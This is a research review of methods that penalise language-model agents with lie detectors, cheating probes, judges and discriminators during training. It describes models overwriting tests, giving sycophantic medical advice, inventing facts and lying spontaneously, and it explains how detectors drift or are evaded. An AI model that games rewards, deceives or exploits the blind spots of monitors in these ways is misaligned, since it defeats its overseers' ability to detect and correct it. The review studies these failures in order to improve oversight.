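*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, a method close to this design, in which the reward model reads the policy's internal activations as well as its text. After every policy update, R2M takes the highest-scored and lowest-scored responses to each prompt and trains the reward model to widen the gap between them, without any new labels. The method improved win rates on a chatbot benchmark by 5.2% to 8.0% over ordinary training, so training a reward model on its own rankings can help when the initial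 model is mostly right. But if a cheating response gets the highest score in its group, the update raises that score further. The design also ties the reward model closely to one policy, since another policy's activations may encode the same behavior differently.

Outside grounding has to provide information that neither the agent nor the evaluator can change. Cooper's answer checker does this because its verdict on a given response stays the same as the policy and reward model change. Wang and colleagues recommend human preference data or adversarial training, which trains the evaluator to catch the policy's current exploits. Adversarial training seems a weaker safeguard for intent because someone still has to decide which behaviors are exploits.

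Cooper suggests that the outside source can be incomplete if the cases it flags are reliable. For a coding agent, a program that searches for expected test outputs copied into the code would miss many kinds of cheating but would rarely flag honest work. A developer could label what it flags as cheating and leave everything else unlabeled. This would stop the intent model from drifting on hard-coded outputs. It would not help with cheating that the search can't find, where the shared shortcut is most likely to form, so the developer would still need anchor data from people.

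### Running the test on an intent model

A relearning test for an intent model needs some changes, because a language-model agent can't sensibly start from random weights. The procedure might look like this:

1. At the end of training, the developer freezes the intent model and keeps the task reward and penalty weight as they were.
2. Each new agent starts from a copy of the language model saved before any penalty applied, with a new random seed.
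3. The new agents train on the task reward minus the frozen penalty, some for as long as the original agent and some for several times longer, in view of the insulin result.
4. People or hidden tests, and not the intent model, measure how often each agent cheats and how often it solves the task honestly.

If the second step started from copies of the fully trained agent, they would pass almost automatically, because an agent that never cheats can't discover that cheating is now rewarded. A harsher version would start some agents from a model that the developer had deliberately trained to cheat.

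Frequent cheating by the new agents wouldn't by itself prove co-adaptation, because any frozen model may become unreliable if agents train against it for long enough. Two comparison groups help separate these explanations.

| New agents train against | Cheating rate in an invented example |
|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 60% |
| Frozen intent model from before training | 20% |
| Frozen intent model from the end of training | 50% |

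If the original agent cheats 1% of the time, these results would mean that the final intent model has lost most of its ability to train new agents to be honest, even though the original agent looks almost perfect. If the last two groups had both cheated 20% of the time, ordinary staleness would be the better explanation. The developer would need several new agents per group, and preferably several intent models, because McKinney and colleagues' single-network results on the grid ranged from very good to near zero, so one relearner could have given either impression.

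Beigi and colleagues ran a similar retraining test on *IR³*, but their reward came from a finished model, so it could not co-adapt.

Even a clean pass would show only that the penalty leads new agents to the same behavior, which more than one goal can explain. The developer should therefore also score the new agents on tasks with weak tests, where an incorrect program can still pass.

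## Language models trained against detectors of deception and cheating

The experiments closest to an intent penalty train language models against detectors of lies, cheating and made-up facts. These behaviors are narrower than a goal and easier to check, so researchers can compare the detector's output with what the model did.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used a lie detector to help label training data. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with much larger models. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) penalized cheating directly during reinforcement learning. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for correcting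 its own false claims.

| Study | What the detector inferred | What it read | How its output entered training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cundy and Gleave; Hollinsworth and colleagues | Whether a response was a lie | The original model's activations | Through the labels that a reward model learned from |
| Wong and colleagues | Deception, flattery, false claims or cheating, depending on the task and detector | The current policy's activations, or its text | As a penalty on the reward, or by dropping flagged responses |
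| Prasad and colleagues | Whether a correction or retraction fixed a false claim | A frozen copy of the original model | As part of the reward |

All of these detectors had fixed weights while the policy trained, so the experiments provide evidence about frozen intent models but little direct evidence about refreshed or concurrent ones. The probe that Wong and colleagues used is a partial exception, because it read the activations of the policy being trained.

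### Lie detectors in preference learning

People who rank a model's answers may prefer a convincing lie to the truth if they don't notice the lie. Cundy and Gleave imagine a developer with cheap labelers who make this mistake and expensive ones who don't. The developer wants an honest model without paying the expensive labelers to check everything, and proceeds as follows:

1. Expensive labelers mark responses in 5% of the dataset as truthful or deceptive, and the developer fits a linear probe to the original model's activations on those responses.
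2. The probe runs on the rest of the dataset, where every example has one truthful and one deceptive response. Expensive labelers score the responses that it flags, and cheap labelers score the others.
3. These scores determine which response in each pair counts as better, and a reward model learns from the pairs.
4. The language model trains to score well on the reward model, with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model.

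The dataset has about 65,000 examples. Each gives the model some facts and a question about them, and the lie contradicts those facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently.

Cundy and Gleave simulated the labelers. An unnoticed lie scored 2, the truth 1 and a flagged lie −1. The probability that a lie counts as better than the truth is

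exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth))

which gives 73% for an unnoticed lie and 12% for a flagged one. (Cundy and Gleave's paper gives the second figure as 5%, but the formula yields 12%, as Hollinsworth and colleagues state.)

Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B with two algorithms, GRPO and DPO. GRPO generates several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. DPO learns from fixed pairs of responses and doesn't generate new ones during training. The main variable was the detector's true positive rate, the share of lies it flags.

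| Algorithm | Detector's true positive rate | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Before this training, the model lied in about 22% of its responses. Training against the better detector made it lie less often, while training against the worse one made it lie almost every time.

The average reward for a lie can't explain this, because it is lower than the truth's score of 1 with both detectors. A typical lie from the dataset scores 0.05 × 2 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.85 with the 95% detector and 0.43 × 2 − 0.57 × 1 = 0.29 with the 57% detector. But an undetected lie scores 2, and a policy can learn to tell only lies of that kind if the reward model has learned to recognize them. The weaker detector leaves 43 of every 100 lies unflagged and the stronger one leaves 5, so with the weaker detector the reward model gets more than eight times as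 many examples of lies that tend to score higher than the truth.

Cundy and Gleave give a similar explanation, attributing the honest policies at high true positive rates to a reward model that failed to pick up on the few undetected lies. Another of their experiments supports this. When they trained a more powerful reward model on the true scores, policies generally lied more at the same true positive rate.

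The policy's honesty therefore depended partly on the reward model's limitations. Under the 95% detector, an undetected lie still scored highest, but training didn't find that behavior. A reward model that needed fewer examples to learn might have led the policy to it.

The strength of the KL penalty also mattered. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought the rate of lying close to zero, while with a weak one about 90% of responses were undetected lies. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, the penalty's strength made much less difference. DPO kept lies below 25% at realistic true positive rates, probably because it gives the policy no feedback on its own attempts. Developers training agents may not have that advantage, since agents usually learn by trying things out.

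Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, limiting exploration, and keeping the policy close to a trusted honest model. They also recommend holding some monitors out of training to check whether the policy has adapted to the ones used in training.

### Larger models and spontaneous lies

This method could work better on larger models if their activations are easier for a probe to read, or worse if their reward models need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion, and let each policy move about the same distance from its reference model.

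Larger models told fewer undetected lies. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of responses for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The largest model had only one run, but the trend remained significant when that model was excluded, for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies.

Some of this improvement came from the larger models being more honest to begin with. The smallest original models lied in about 80% of their responses and the largest in fewer than 20%. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that how strongly the reward model preferred undetected lies and how often the reference model already lied both predicted how much the final policy lied. In most settings the two mattered about equally. With weaker detectors, larger reward models preferred undetected lies more strongly, as Cundy and Gleave had feared, but the larger models' greater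 initial honesty outweighed this.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a version without expensive labelers in the second stage. It gave every flagged response a score of −1, whether or not it was a lie, which is closer to an automatic intent penalty. This version worked about as well as the full method, with roughly 10% to 20% undetected lies when the detector caught at least 90%.

It worked even when the detector raised many false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the detector for an 8-billion-parameter model on a different dataset, and it flagged about half of the truthful responses in held-out examples from the main dataset, yet the final policy lied no more than under the full method. They suggest that obviously honest responses still scored higher on average than ambiguous ones, but they did not test this. In the full method, that many false alarms would send a large share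 of truthful responses to the expensive labelers and remove much of the saving.

#### Did the probe go stale?

Hollinsworth and colleagues measured undetected lies with a probe trained on the original model's activations. That probe might have missed lies that a newer one would catch, so they retrained it on the final policy's activations for the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models, with three seeds each. The rate of undetected lies changed by no more than the variation between seeds.

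This is reassuring about the measurements, but it doesn't show how refreshing the detector during training would affect the policy, because the retrained probe wasn't used for that. The original probe influenced the policy only through the labels, and the limit on KL divergence kept the policy close to its reference model.

A frozen probe can fail even when the model isn't trained against it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an experiment in which deception probes were tested on unfamiliar material after the models had gone through reinforcement learning that never used the probes. The probes' average AUC across four models was 0.376. Random guessing scores 0.5, so the probes tended to rank honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones, although results varied widely between models.

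In the same paper's tests, probes fitted only to cases where the model complied scored near zero at the final layer, ranking true and false almost exactly backward. Probes fitted to a mixture of compliant and deceptive cases scored 1.000. The activations still contained the information, but the first set of probes decoded it incorrectly. This is a reason to use varied anchor data for an intent model, as well as to refit it.

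#### Lies that nobody asked for

The most worrying result in the scaling study is that the detector caught few of the lies the models told without being instructed to. Hollinsworth and colleagues usually prompted the model to deceive, to generate examples in its own style, but 271 of 2,979 deceptive test responses from the 8-billion-parameter model and 122 of 2,928 from the 70-billion-parameter model came without such a prompt. At the threshold used in practice, the detector flagged 9% of these spontaneous lies for the smaller model and 2% for the larger.

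The next table shows how often the detector gave a lie a higher score than the truthful response to the same prompt. Random guessing would do so half the time.

| Model | Detector's training data | Spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | The model's own responses | 0.61 |
| 8 billion | Responses from other sources | 0.54 |
| 70 billion | The model's own responses | 0.72 |
| 70 billion | Responses from other sources | 0.53 |

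For instructed lies, the figure was between 0.90 and 1.00. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the spontaneous lies were subtle. Many misled by omission or euphemism, and several revealed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful response did. An automatic judge labeled them, so a few may not have been lies.

Even so, a true positive rate of 99% on this dataset mostly measures how well the detector recognizes lies told on request. An intent model could have the same weakness if its examples of bad goals came from models told to act badly. It might recognize a model playing a role but miss one that had learned a bad goal in training.

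### A direct penalty on cheating

Wong and colleagues put the detector inside the reinforcement learning loop, which makes their study the nearest test of a frozen intent penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three tasks where it learns to cheat without any prompting to do so:

| Task | What the developer wants | How the model cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Programs that solve the problem | Overwrites the tests |
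| Medical chat | Advice that agrees with a physician's answer | Agrees with the patient's wrong suggestion |
| Biography | An accurate, detailed paragraph | Invents facts to add detail |

They ran every setup with ten random seeds. Training lasted 400 steps, or 200 for biographies, with 256 responses per step. The model wrote no reasoning before its answers, so the detectors could use only the answer.

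One detector was a probe that read the current policy's activations. For the coding task, Wong and colleagues trained it on examples from other datasets labeled for deceptive intent, so it came fairly close to inferring what the model was trying to do. The other was a judge, a larger language model that scored each response from 0 to 10 for cheating. Neither detector was updated during the policy's training. In the basic version, the penalty for a flagged response equaled the reward for a correct answer, and no gradients passed through the probe.

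On the coding task, most runs still ended in cheating when the model was trained against a judge or a probe. The model became slightly better at solving problems after training against the judge and slightly worse after training against the probe. In both cases, it was much worse at solving problems than a model trained on the same task with no opportunity to cheat.

#### Accuracy and the pattern of errors

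A detector's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it worked as a penalty. Four judges did about equally well on a fixed set of responses, but the model solved 19.4% of test problems after training against GLM 5.1 and 12.7% after training against Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, although four judges are too few to establish a trend.

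To find out why accuracy was such a poor guide, Wong and colleagues built artificial detectors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The 90% and 70% detectors matched or beat real detectors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher.

A comparison of expected rewards helps explain this. A coding response earns 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and the penalty is 3.0. A successful cheat therefore earns 3.5 if the detector misses it and 0.5 if the detector flags it. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time when cheating began to spread. If a 90% accurate detector also wrongly flags a tenth of honest attempts, the averages are:

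cheating: 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8
honest work: 0.35 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

Honest work earns 0.45 more reward. With random errors, the model can't improve on 0.8 by changing how it cheats, because every cheat has the same 10% chance of escaping the penalty. A real detector's errors follow patterns, so some kinds of cheating escape more often than others. In this example, any kind that the detector misses more than 25% of the time earns more than honest work, even if the detector is 90% accurate on average. Training then makes that kind more common, and the detector becomes less accurate on the model's behavior.

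By the same arithmetic, task difficulty matters. If honest attempts succeeded only 20% of the time, honest work would also average 0.8, and the penalty would no longer favor it. Wong and colleagues found that models cheated less on easier problems, with and without a detector. Without one, cheating took over in all runs on the hard set but only 60% of runs on the easy set. Expected rewards can't explain this difference, since an unpenalized cheat always earns the full 3.5. Wong and colleagues suggest that frequent correct answers reinforce honest work, making it harder for cheating to spread.

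### Stronger penalties and activation drift

Wong and colleagues varied how often the detector intervened and how large each penalty was. They summarized the pressure as the average size of the penalty divided by the rest of the reward, measured over the first 20 steps, before cheating emerged.

Stronger pressure suppressed cheating. The strength of the pressure correlated at −0.65 with the share of runs that cheated or broke down. Light penalties did not help, because the model learned to cheat despite occasionally being penalized.

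Stronger pressure also went with more activation drift. Wong and colleagues measured drift by running the probe on the trained model's activations and the original model's activations for the same response, then subtracting the original model's score from the trained model's. A negative difference means that training changed the activations so that the probe scores the same text as more innocent. The correlation between pressure and this difference was weak (−0.24), but it matters because drift may make the probe useless for monitoring as well as for training.

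In the basic probe runs, drift averaged −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the policy received only a numerical reward. Blocking gradients through the probe, which Fel and colleagues proposed to keep training from altering activations directly, therefore doesn't guarantee that the activations will stay readable.

Drift also occurred in runs without cheating. Wong and colleagues trained another probe on cheating responses from three earlier runs of the same coding task. When they repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, cheating never took over and there was no drift. On new seeds, the probe still suppressed cheating, but drift reached −0.32. Apparently, even a probe trained on the right kind of cheating avoided drift only when the new run closely repeated one of the runs that supplied its training data.

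In one run, a very sensitive probe appeared to become more accurate during training but got worse at detecting cheating. The model did not cheat in this run, and the share of responses the probe wrongly flagged fell from about 60% to almost none. But when Wong and colleagues tested the probe on a saved set of cheating responses from other runs, its detection rate had fallen from 89% before training to 48% afterward. If the model had started cheating later, the developer would have been much less likely to notice.

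#### Degenerate runs

The strongest setup used a penalty proportional to the probe's score, weighted at twice the value of a correct answer. In 40% of those runs, the model stopped solving problems and returned only incorrect answers. Wong and colleagues call a run degenerate when it shows no identifiable cheating but its rate of correct answers is less than half the original model's. They count such runs as failures of the penalty.

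In this setup, a response could lose up to 6.0. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time averages 1.55 before the penalty, so an average probe score above about 0.26 would wipe out that reward. If the probe gives ordinary honest work a moderate score, the policy gains more from lowering that score than from solving the problem. This is similar to the early quitting that a per-step penalty can cause, except that the cause here is the size of the penalty rather than the length of the episode.

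Degeneration occurred in only 12 of 670 training runs, all in the coding task. Strong penalties are not necessarily harmful. Hollinsworth and colleagues mention earlier experiments with deception probes in the training loop, where a large enough KL penalty or enough weight on the probe's penalty prevented evasion. The right weight probably depends on how often the detector flags innocent behavior.

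#### Dropping flagged responses

Wong and colleagues also tried screening, which excludes flagged responses from the policy update instead of penalizing them. With probes, screening completely avoided activation drift. A likely reason is that dropped responses are neither rewarded nor punished, so the policy gets less information about the detector.

But screening did not always stop cheating, and it brought no benefit with judges. It failed in four of ten coding runs even when Wong and colleagues used the true labels to remove every response that counted as cheating. Some of the remaining responses overwrote the tests but didn't count as cheating, for instance because the program was also correct. Training on those responses reinforced overwriting the tests, and nothing taught the model that this was wrong.

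### Better designs on two other tasks

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the medical and biography tasks. They lowered the detectors' thresholds to flag more responses and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge and switched the probes from penalties to screening. The table shows how much the improved designs reduced cheating compared with training without a detector.

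| Task | Detector | Change in cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | −22.4 percentage points |
| Medical chat | Judge | −23.2 percentage points |
| Biography | Probe | −9 percentage points |
| Biography | Judge | −86.2 percentage points |

On medical chat, both detectors reduced cheating to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss in performance. The basic probe had not reduced cheating on either task, and the basic judge had reduced it somewhat on medical chat but not on biographies.

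The successful medical probe was a poor classifier by ordinary standards. Its AUC was 0.65, and at the threshold used it flagged 75% of cheating responses but also 48% of innocent ones. If the probe had been used as a penalty, so many false alarms could have done serious damage. With screening, a false alarm only removes a training example, which may be why a weak probe was good enough.

The biography probe was less successful, detecting only about 30% of the cheating that emerged during the run, compared with 68% of false claims in its training data. The biography judge stopped the cheating, but the model missed most of the possible improvement in accuracy. On average, 32% of its factual claims were correct, compared with 23% before training, 11% after training without a detector, and 49% after training without the loophole. Wong and colleagues conclude that none of their methods fully prevented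 cheating without some effect on performance.

These results come from one small model and from cheats that the researchers already knew about. The researchers also used examples from the tasks to set some of the detectors' thresholds. Like the labeled examples in *IR³*, this requires knowledge that a developer facing an unfamiliar bad goal would not have.

### A favorable case

*Features as Rewards* comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and reports a success with probes. Prasad and colleagues wanted Gemma-3-12B, a language model from Google, to make fewer false claims in long answers. Their method has three stages:

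1. Probes find factual claims in the model's answer and estimate which of them are false.
2. For each suspicious claim, the program asks the model to keep, retract or correct it.
3. Another probe reads the reply through a frozen copy of the original model and estimates whether it fixed the problem. The reward is this estimate multiplied by scores for legibility and staying on topic.

A stronger model with web search had labeled the examples used to train the probes. Running the reward probes for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while using the stronger model as the judge throughout would have cost about $344,000.

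The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the trained model making fewer mistakes in the first place, and another 13 came from successful corrections and retractions. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which led the model to write the rest more carefully. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, the original model made about 31% fewer false claims, so training accounts for only part of the 58% reduction.

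The model showed little sign of having learned to exploit the probes. It made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't become vague. Prasad and colleagues also ran the reward probes on the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's and used them to choose the best of 32 replies. The chosen replies fixed false claims about as often with either set of activations. This result, from a single seed, is the opposite of the drift that Wong and colleagues found.

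The frozen copy is probably part of the reason. The policy could not raise its reward by changing its own activations, because the probe didn't read them. It could still have found wording that misled the probe, but Prasad and colleagues think learning the intended behavior was easier. They acknowledge that this might change with further training.

Prasad and colleagues' setup also gave the model less incentive to deceive than the coding task gave it to cheat. Overwriting the tests earned the full reward for a correct program, whereas a false claim earned nothing extra. An unwanted goal that helps the agent succeed at its task is more like overwriting the tests. The result therefore supports using frozen activations, but it doesn't show that they would still work if the agent gained from being misread.

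### Should developers train on these signals at all?

Some AI safety researchers call training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". According to *goodfire and training on interpretability*, they argue that optimization pressure on such a tool eventually degrades it. Earlier research on chains of thought, the reasoning that some models write before answering, suggests a similar problem. According to Wong and colleagues' summary of that research, penalizing this reasoning can make it less informative without stopping the cheating.

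The objection holds even if the penalty works. A detector kept out of training can provide an independent test of the finished model. Once a developer has trained a model against the detector, a good score could mean either a better model or a less reliable detector. Keeping a second detector in reserve helps only if its errors differ from the first one's. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three judges the model had never trained against.

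Goodfire's *intentional design* argues for using interpretability to shape training. It compares current training to an expensive lottery ticket, because developers choose the data and objective but understand the effects only afterward. If developers could see what a model was learning during training, they might be able to correct it earlier.

Supporters can also build on Hubinger's case for oversight throughout training. A highly capable deceiver might fool any detector, but a model may have to pass through a cruder stage of deception first, and a penalty at that stage could stop it from going further. This requires the detector to work well from the start. The scaling study gives reason to doubt that it would, because the detector missed nearly all the spontaneous lies before any policy had trained against it.

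Neel Nanda, a coauthor of Wong and colleagues' paper, writes in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that he does not know whether using these methods on the most capable models would do more good than harm. He argues that they could plausibly help a great deal with safety, and that not doing the research to find out would be a clear mistake. He also expects the engineering burden to keep them out of frontier training in the near future.

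*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* agrees with critics about the straightforward version of this training for language models, but still supports research on other designs. Its example is the human brain. People can feel bad because they believe a distant friend is suffering, even when they can't see or hear the friend. The post takes this as evidence that a learning system can base rewards on its own internal beliefs. The example shows that such a system can exist, but not that developers know how to build one with a language model.

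The experiments support neither a ban on training against detectors nor a general endorsement of it. Probe penalties on live activations caused drift, sometimes without any visible cheating, as the critics would expect. Screening avoided the drift, and training with the frozen copy in *Features as Rewards* was useful and did no obvious damage to the probes. But the critics' claim is about what happens eventually, and the successful runs lasted only a few hundred steps. Much longer runs against the same detectors would test that claim better than another small improvement in accuracy.

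## Which stabilizing methods carry over to penalties on inferred goals

The detectors in those language-model experiments stayed fixed, but since 2025 several research groups have improved modern generative models by training a discriminator jointly with them. All of these groups used the discriminator for imitation. Imitation is easier than inferring a goal for three reasons, and a stabilizing method that depends on one of them may fail when applied to an intent penalty. First, demonstrations stay valid as the policy changes, whereas training an intent model requires trusted labels for goals that nobody observes. Second, a discriminator that can no longer separate policy from expert may be a sign of success, but an intent model that can no longer separate good goals from bad may be failing to detect the bad ones. Third, an imitator has to resemble its expert, while an agent under an intent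 penalty only has to look acceptable.

### Joint training since 2025

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords under a live melody without seeing the upcoming notes. A model trained by reinforcement learning on a reward for harmony can easily exploit it by repeating a few safe chords. A musician who tried an earlier model of this kind complained that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords". Wu and colleagues therefore trained a discriminator to tell the model's chord sequences from those in real songs, and added GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), to the reward for harmony and a set of fixed penalties.

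In the table, harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the current chord, and diversity is roughly the number of distinct chord patterns.

| Chords from | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Model trained with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost variety without making the harmony worse. In live sessions, twelve experienced musicians rated the new model as quicker to adapt than the earlier one and felt more in control when playing with it.

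Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied joint training to language models that solve problems step by step. Their discriminator learns from worked solutions and scores the policy's reasoning, and those scores are the policy's only reward. On grade-school math, Qwen2.5-7B solved 85.8% of test problems after this training, compared with 70.1% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same solutions and 89.0% after reinforcement learning with an external answer checker. The best of three versions of the method beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and task. The versions differed in how often they scored the reasoning. The one that scored every token was much less stable, and the same Qwen model solved only 38.4% with it.

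*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, July 2026) combines demonstrations with a checker. A discriminator estimates the probability that a person (or another trusted demonstrator) wrote the answer, and the policy receives that probability as its reward only if the answer passes the check. On bug fixing, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the fixes stayed as small as human ones. Training on the checker alone reached similar accuracy by rewriting whole programs. On story writing, the share of stories that a judge preferred to human ones rose from 2% to 22%. Training on a judge's verdicts alone did slightly better on this measure, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

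Damani and colleagues' third task resembles the earlier coding-agent examples. The model had to solve arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by editing the file that tested its answer. Joint training raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, and the model cheated in about 1% of answers. When they instead fine-tuned the model on the demonstrations and then trained it against the checker, it cheated in more than 96% of answers, even with a KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model.

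Cheating appeared briefly around step 30 of the joint run, then fell back to almost nothing. Damani and colleagues suspect that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to use it as a sign that an answer came from the model. The formula for the best discriminator's output, D*, fits this explanation. A tenth of the demonstrations also cheated, so if half of the model's passing answers did, D* would be 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 for a cheating answer and 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64 for an honest one. This is probably the best example so far of a concurrently trained model stopping an exploit during training. However, Damani and colleagues write that their engineering reduced the instability of adversarial training but "did not eliminate it".

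### How often the discriminator learns

These systems update their discriminators at very different rates.

| System | Warm-up | Later updates |
|---|---|---|
| Music | One discriminator update per five policy updates, for 200 policy updates | Only when the discriminator's reward has averaged more than 1.0 over the last three policy updates |
| Reasoning | 250 discriminator steps before joint training | Three per policy update |
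| Checker and demonstrations | 20 discriminator steps before joint training | Only when accuracy on the latest batch is below 80% |

A reward of 1.0 in the music system corresponds to a D of about 0.63, so after the warm-up the discriminator updates only when it rates the policy's chords as fairly realistic. Wu and colleagues' discriminator had only 67 updates in a run of 1,000 policy updates, and 40 of those came during the warm-up. The reasoning discriminator had about 45 times as many updates per policy update.

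Wu and colleagues chose their ratio because they worry that a discriminator that gets too far ahead of the policy gives it no useful signal, while Fanconi and colleagues worry that the policy can exploit a discriminator that falls behind. As with learning rates and spectral normalization, the right setting seems to depend on the task, so a developer can't simply copy a ratio.

Warming up should carry over to an intent penalty, since an untrained intent model gives meaningless scores.

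The rules for later updates are harder to transfer. The accuracy rule needs correct labels for the agent's latest work. If the intent model labeled that work itself, its accuracy would always be 100% and it would never update. The 80% ceiling would also be the wrong target, because an intent model should separate cheating from honest work as accurately as possible.

The music rule needs only the policy's reward, so a developer could adapt it to an intent penalty by refitting the intent model whenever the average penalty falls below some level. But the penalty can be low either because the agent is honest or because it is disguising its intent, so the rule would be more useful for deciding when to have people label a sample of the agent's recent work.

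A developer could also avoid updating the learned reward by making it harder to exploit beforehand. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained reward models on adversarial examples and then froze them. Policies trained against these models drifted less, and a language-model judge modestly preferred their answers.

### Anchor data and replay

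All of these schedules rely on anchor data, which are examples whose labels stay true as the policy changes. A bug fix written by a human, for instance, is still correctly labeled as human after the policy has changed, so each refit can use it to correct the discriminator. Damani and colleagues had between 15,000 and 25,000 demonstrations for each task.

An intent model's labels for acts also stay valid for the whole run. For example, a program that overwrites its tests is cheating no matter who wrote it. But a label for the goal behind the act can become wrong, because an agent can keep writing the same program after its reasons have changed.

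#### Labels from answers

Fanconi and colleagues found that labeling examples only by their source was not enough, even for imitation. When they labeled every expert solution as good and every policy attempt as bad, a small Qwen model solved 31% of the math problems. When they also labeled policy attempts as good if the final answer matched the expert's, it solved 56%, and the correlation between the learned reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47. The discriminator trained without the answers had apparently learned mostly about style.

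This large improvement came from information that an intent-penalty scheme lacks. The nearest equivalent for a coding agent would be a set of hidden tests. If a program passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones, the agent may have been cheating, or it may have made an honest mistake, so a label based on the hidden tests doesn't establish the agent's intent.

Fanconi and colleagues also made bad examples by corrupting good ones, such as by changing a number or flipping an arithmetic sign in an expert's solution. The corrupted solutions keep the expert's style, so style no longer reveals the label. With all the corruptions in use, the reward's correlation with correctness rose further, to 0.54, and its correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11. A developer could similarly insert hard-coded outputs into honest programs to produce labeled examples of cheating without guessing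 about goals. The drawback is that a detector trained on these examples might miss spontaneous cheating, just as detectors trained on deception that researchers had requested missed most spontaneous deception.

#### What to keep in memory

Replay means training the discriminator on stored examples as well as new ones. Fanconi and colleagues keep the 50 latest batches, an eighth of a 400-step run. Damani and colleagues draw half of each batch from a store of the policy's latest passing answers and half from a store that holds a random sample of all its passing answers so far. They added the second store to counter forgetting and cycling.

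For an intent model, it would matter whether the store keeps the most recent attempts or a random sample of all attempts. Suppose an agent cheats in its first 10,000 attempts and then works honestly for the next 990,000, and each store holds 10,000 examples. The store of recent attempts would contain no cheating, and the random sample would contain about 100 cases. Drawing a fixed share of every batch from a separate archive of labeled cheating would keep all the archived cases in use.

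Replay should work well for an intent model that reads behavior. If the model is a probe that reads the policy's activations, the developer has to store the text and run it through the current policy again, because training has changed the network since the earlier activations were saved. Replay also preserves labeling mistakes if the stored labels came from the intent model's own guesses, since deceptive behavior that it once misjudged as honest would keep that label in the archive.

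#### What to leave out

Limiting the discriminator's inputs is another way to protect it. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator the full text of stories, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. Training was steadier and reached higher rewards when the discriminator instead received another language model's short description of each story's plot, style and tone.

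An intent model could also benefit from having irrelevant features removed from its input. For example, removing comments from programs before the intent model reads them would stop an agent from fooling it by adding reassuring comments to hard-coded answers. However, an agent can hide anything in the part the developer removes, so the developer has to know which features are irrelevant to intent.

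### Turning the output into a reward

Large rewards can destabilize training, so Fanconi and colleagues clipped theirs to a fixed range. Clipping had little effect on accuracy, which ranged from 52% to 58% with limits from 1 to 10 and was 58% with no limits.

The formula that converts the discriminator's output into a reward seems to matter more. Chirra and colleagues had a language model search for a better one. The model combined pairs of known formulas into new candidates, and the program trained a policy with each and kept those whose behavior came closest to the expert's. After three hours and 200 candidates on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders, the best formula was

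r = 0.5·sigmoid(x)·(tanh(x) + 1), with x = log(p_expert/p_policy)

It always lies between 0 and 1. The table compares it with GAIL's reward.

| How often the expert produces the pair, relative to the policy | GAIL's reward | Discovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as often | 1.61 | 0.75 |
| Equally often | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| A quarter as often | 0.22 | 0.01 |

GAIL rewards the worst state-action pair about 14% as much as the best one, while the discovered formula rewards it less than 2% as much. Chirra and colleagues think this is why the formula works better, since a policy no longer collects much reward for nearly random behavior. On the game used for the search, the formula brought the policy 20% closer to the expert than GAIL did and raised returns by 12.5%. It also did better overall on other games and on simulated robots. It beat GAIL in three of five discriminator setups, which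 comprised four regularizers and no regularization. The formula has no theoretical guarantee, though a second search found very similar ones.

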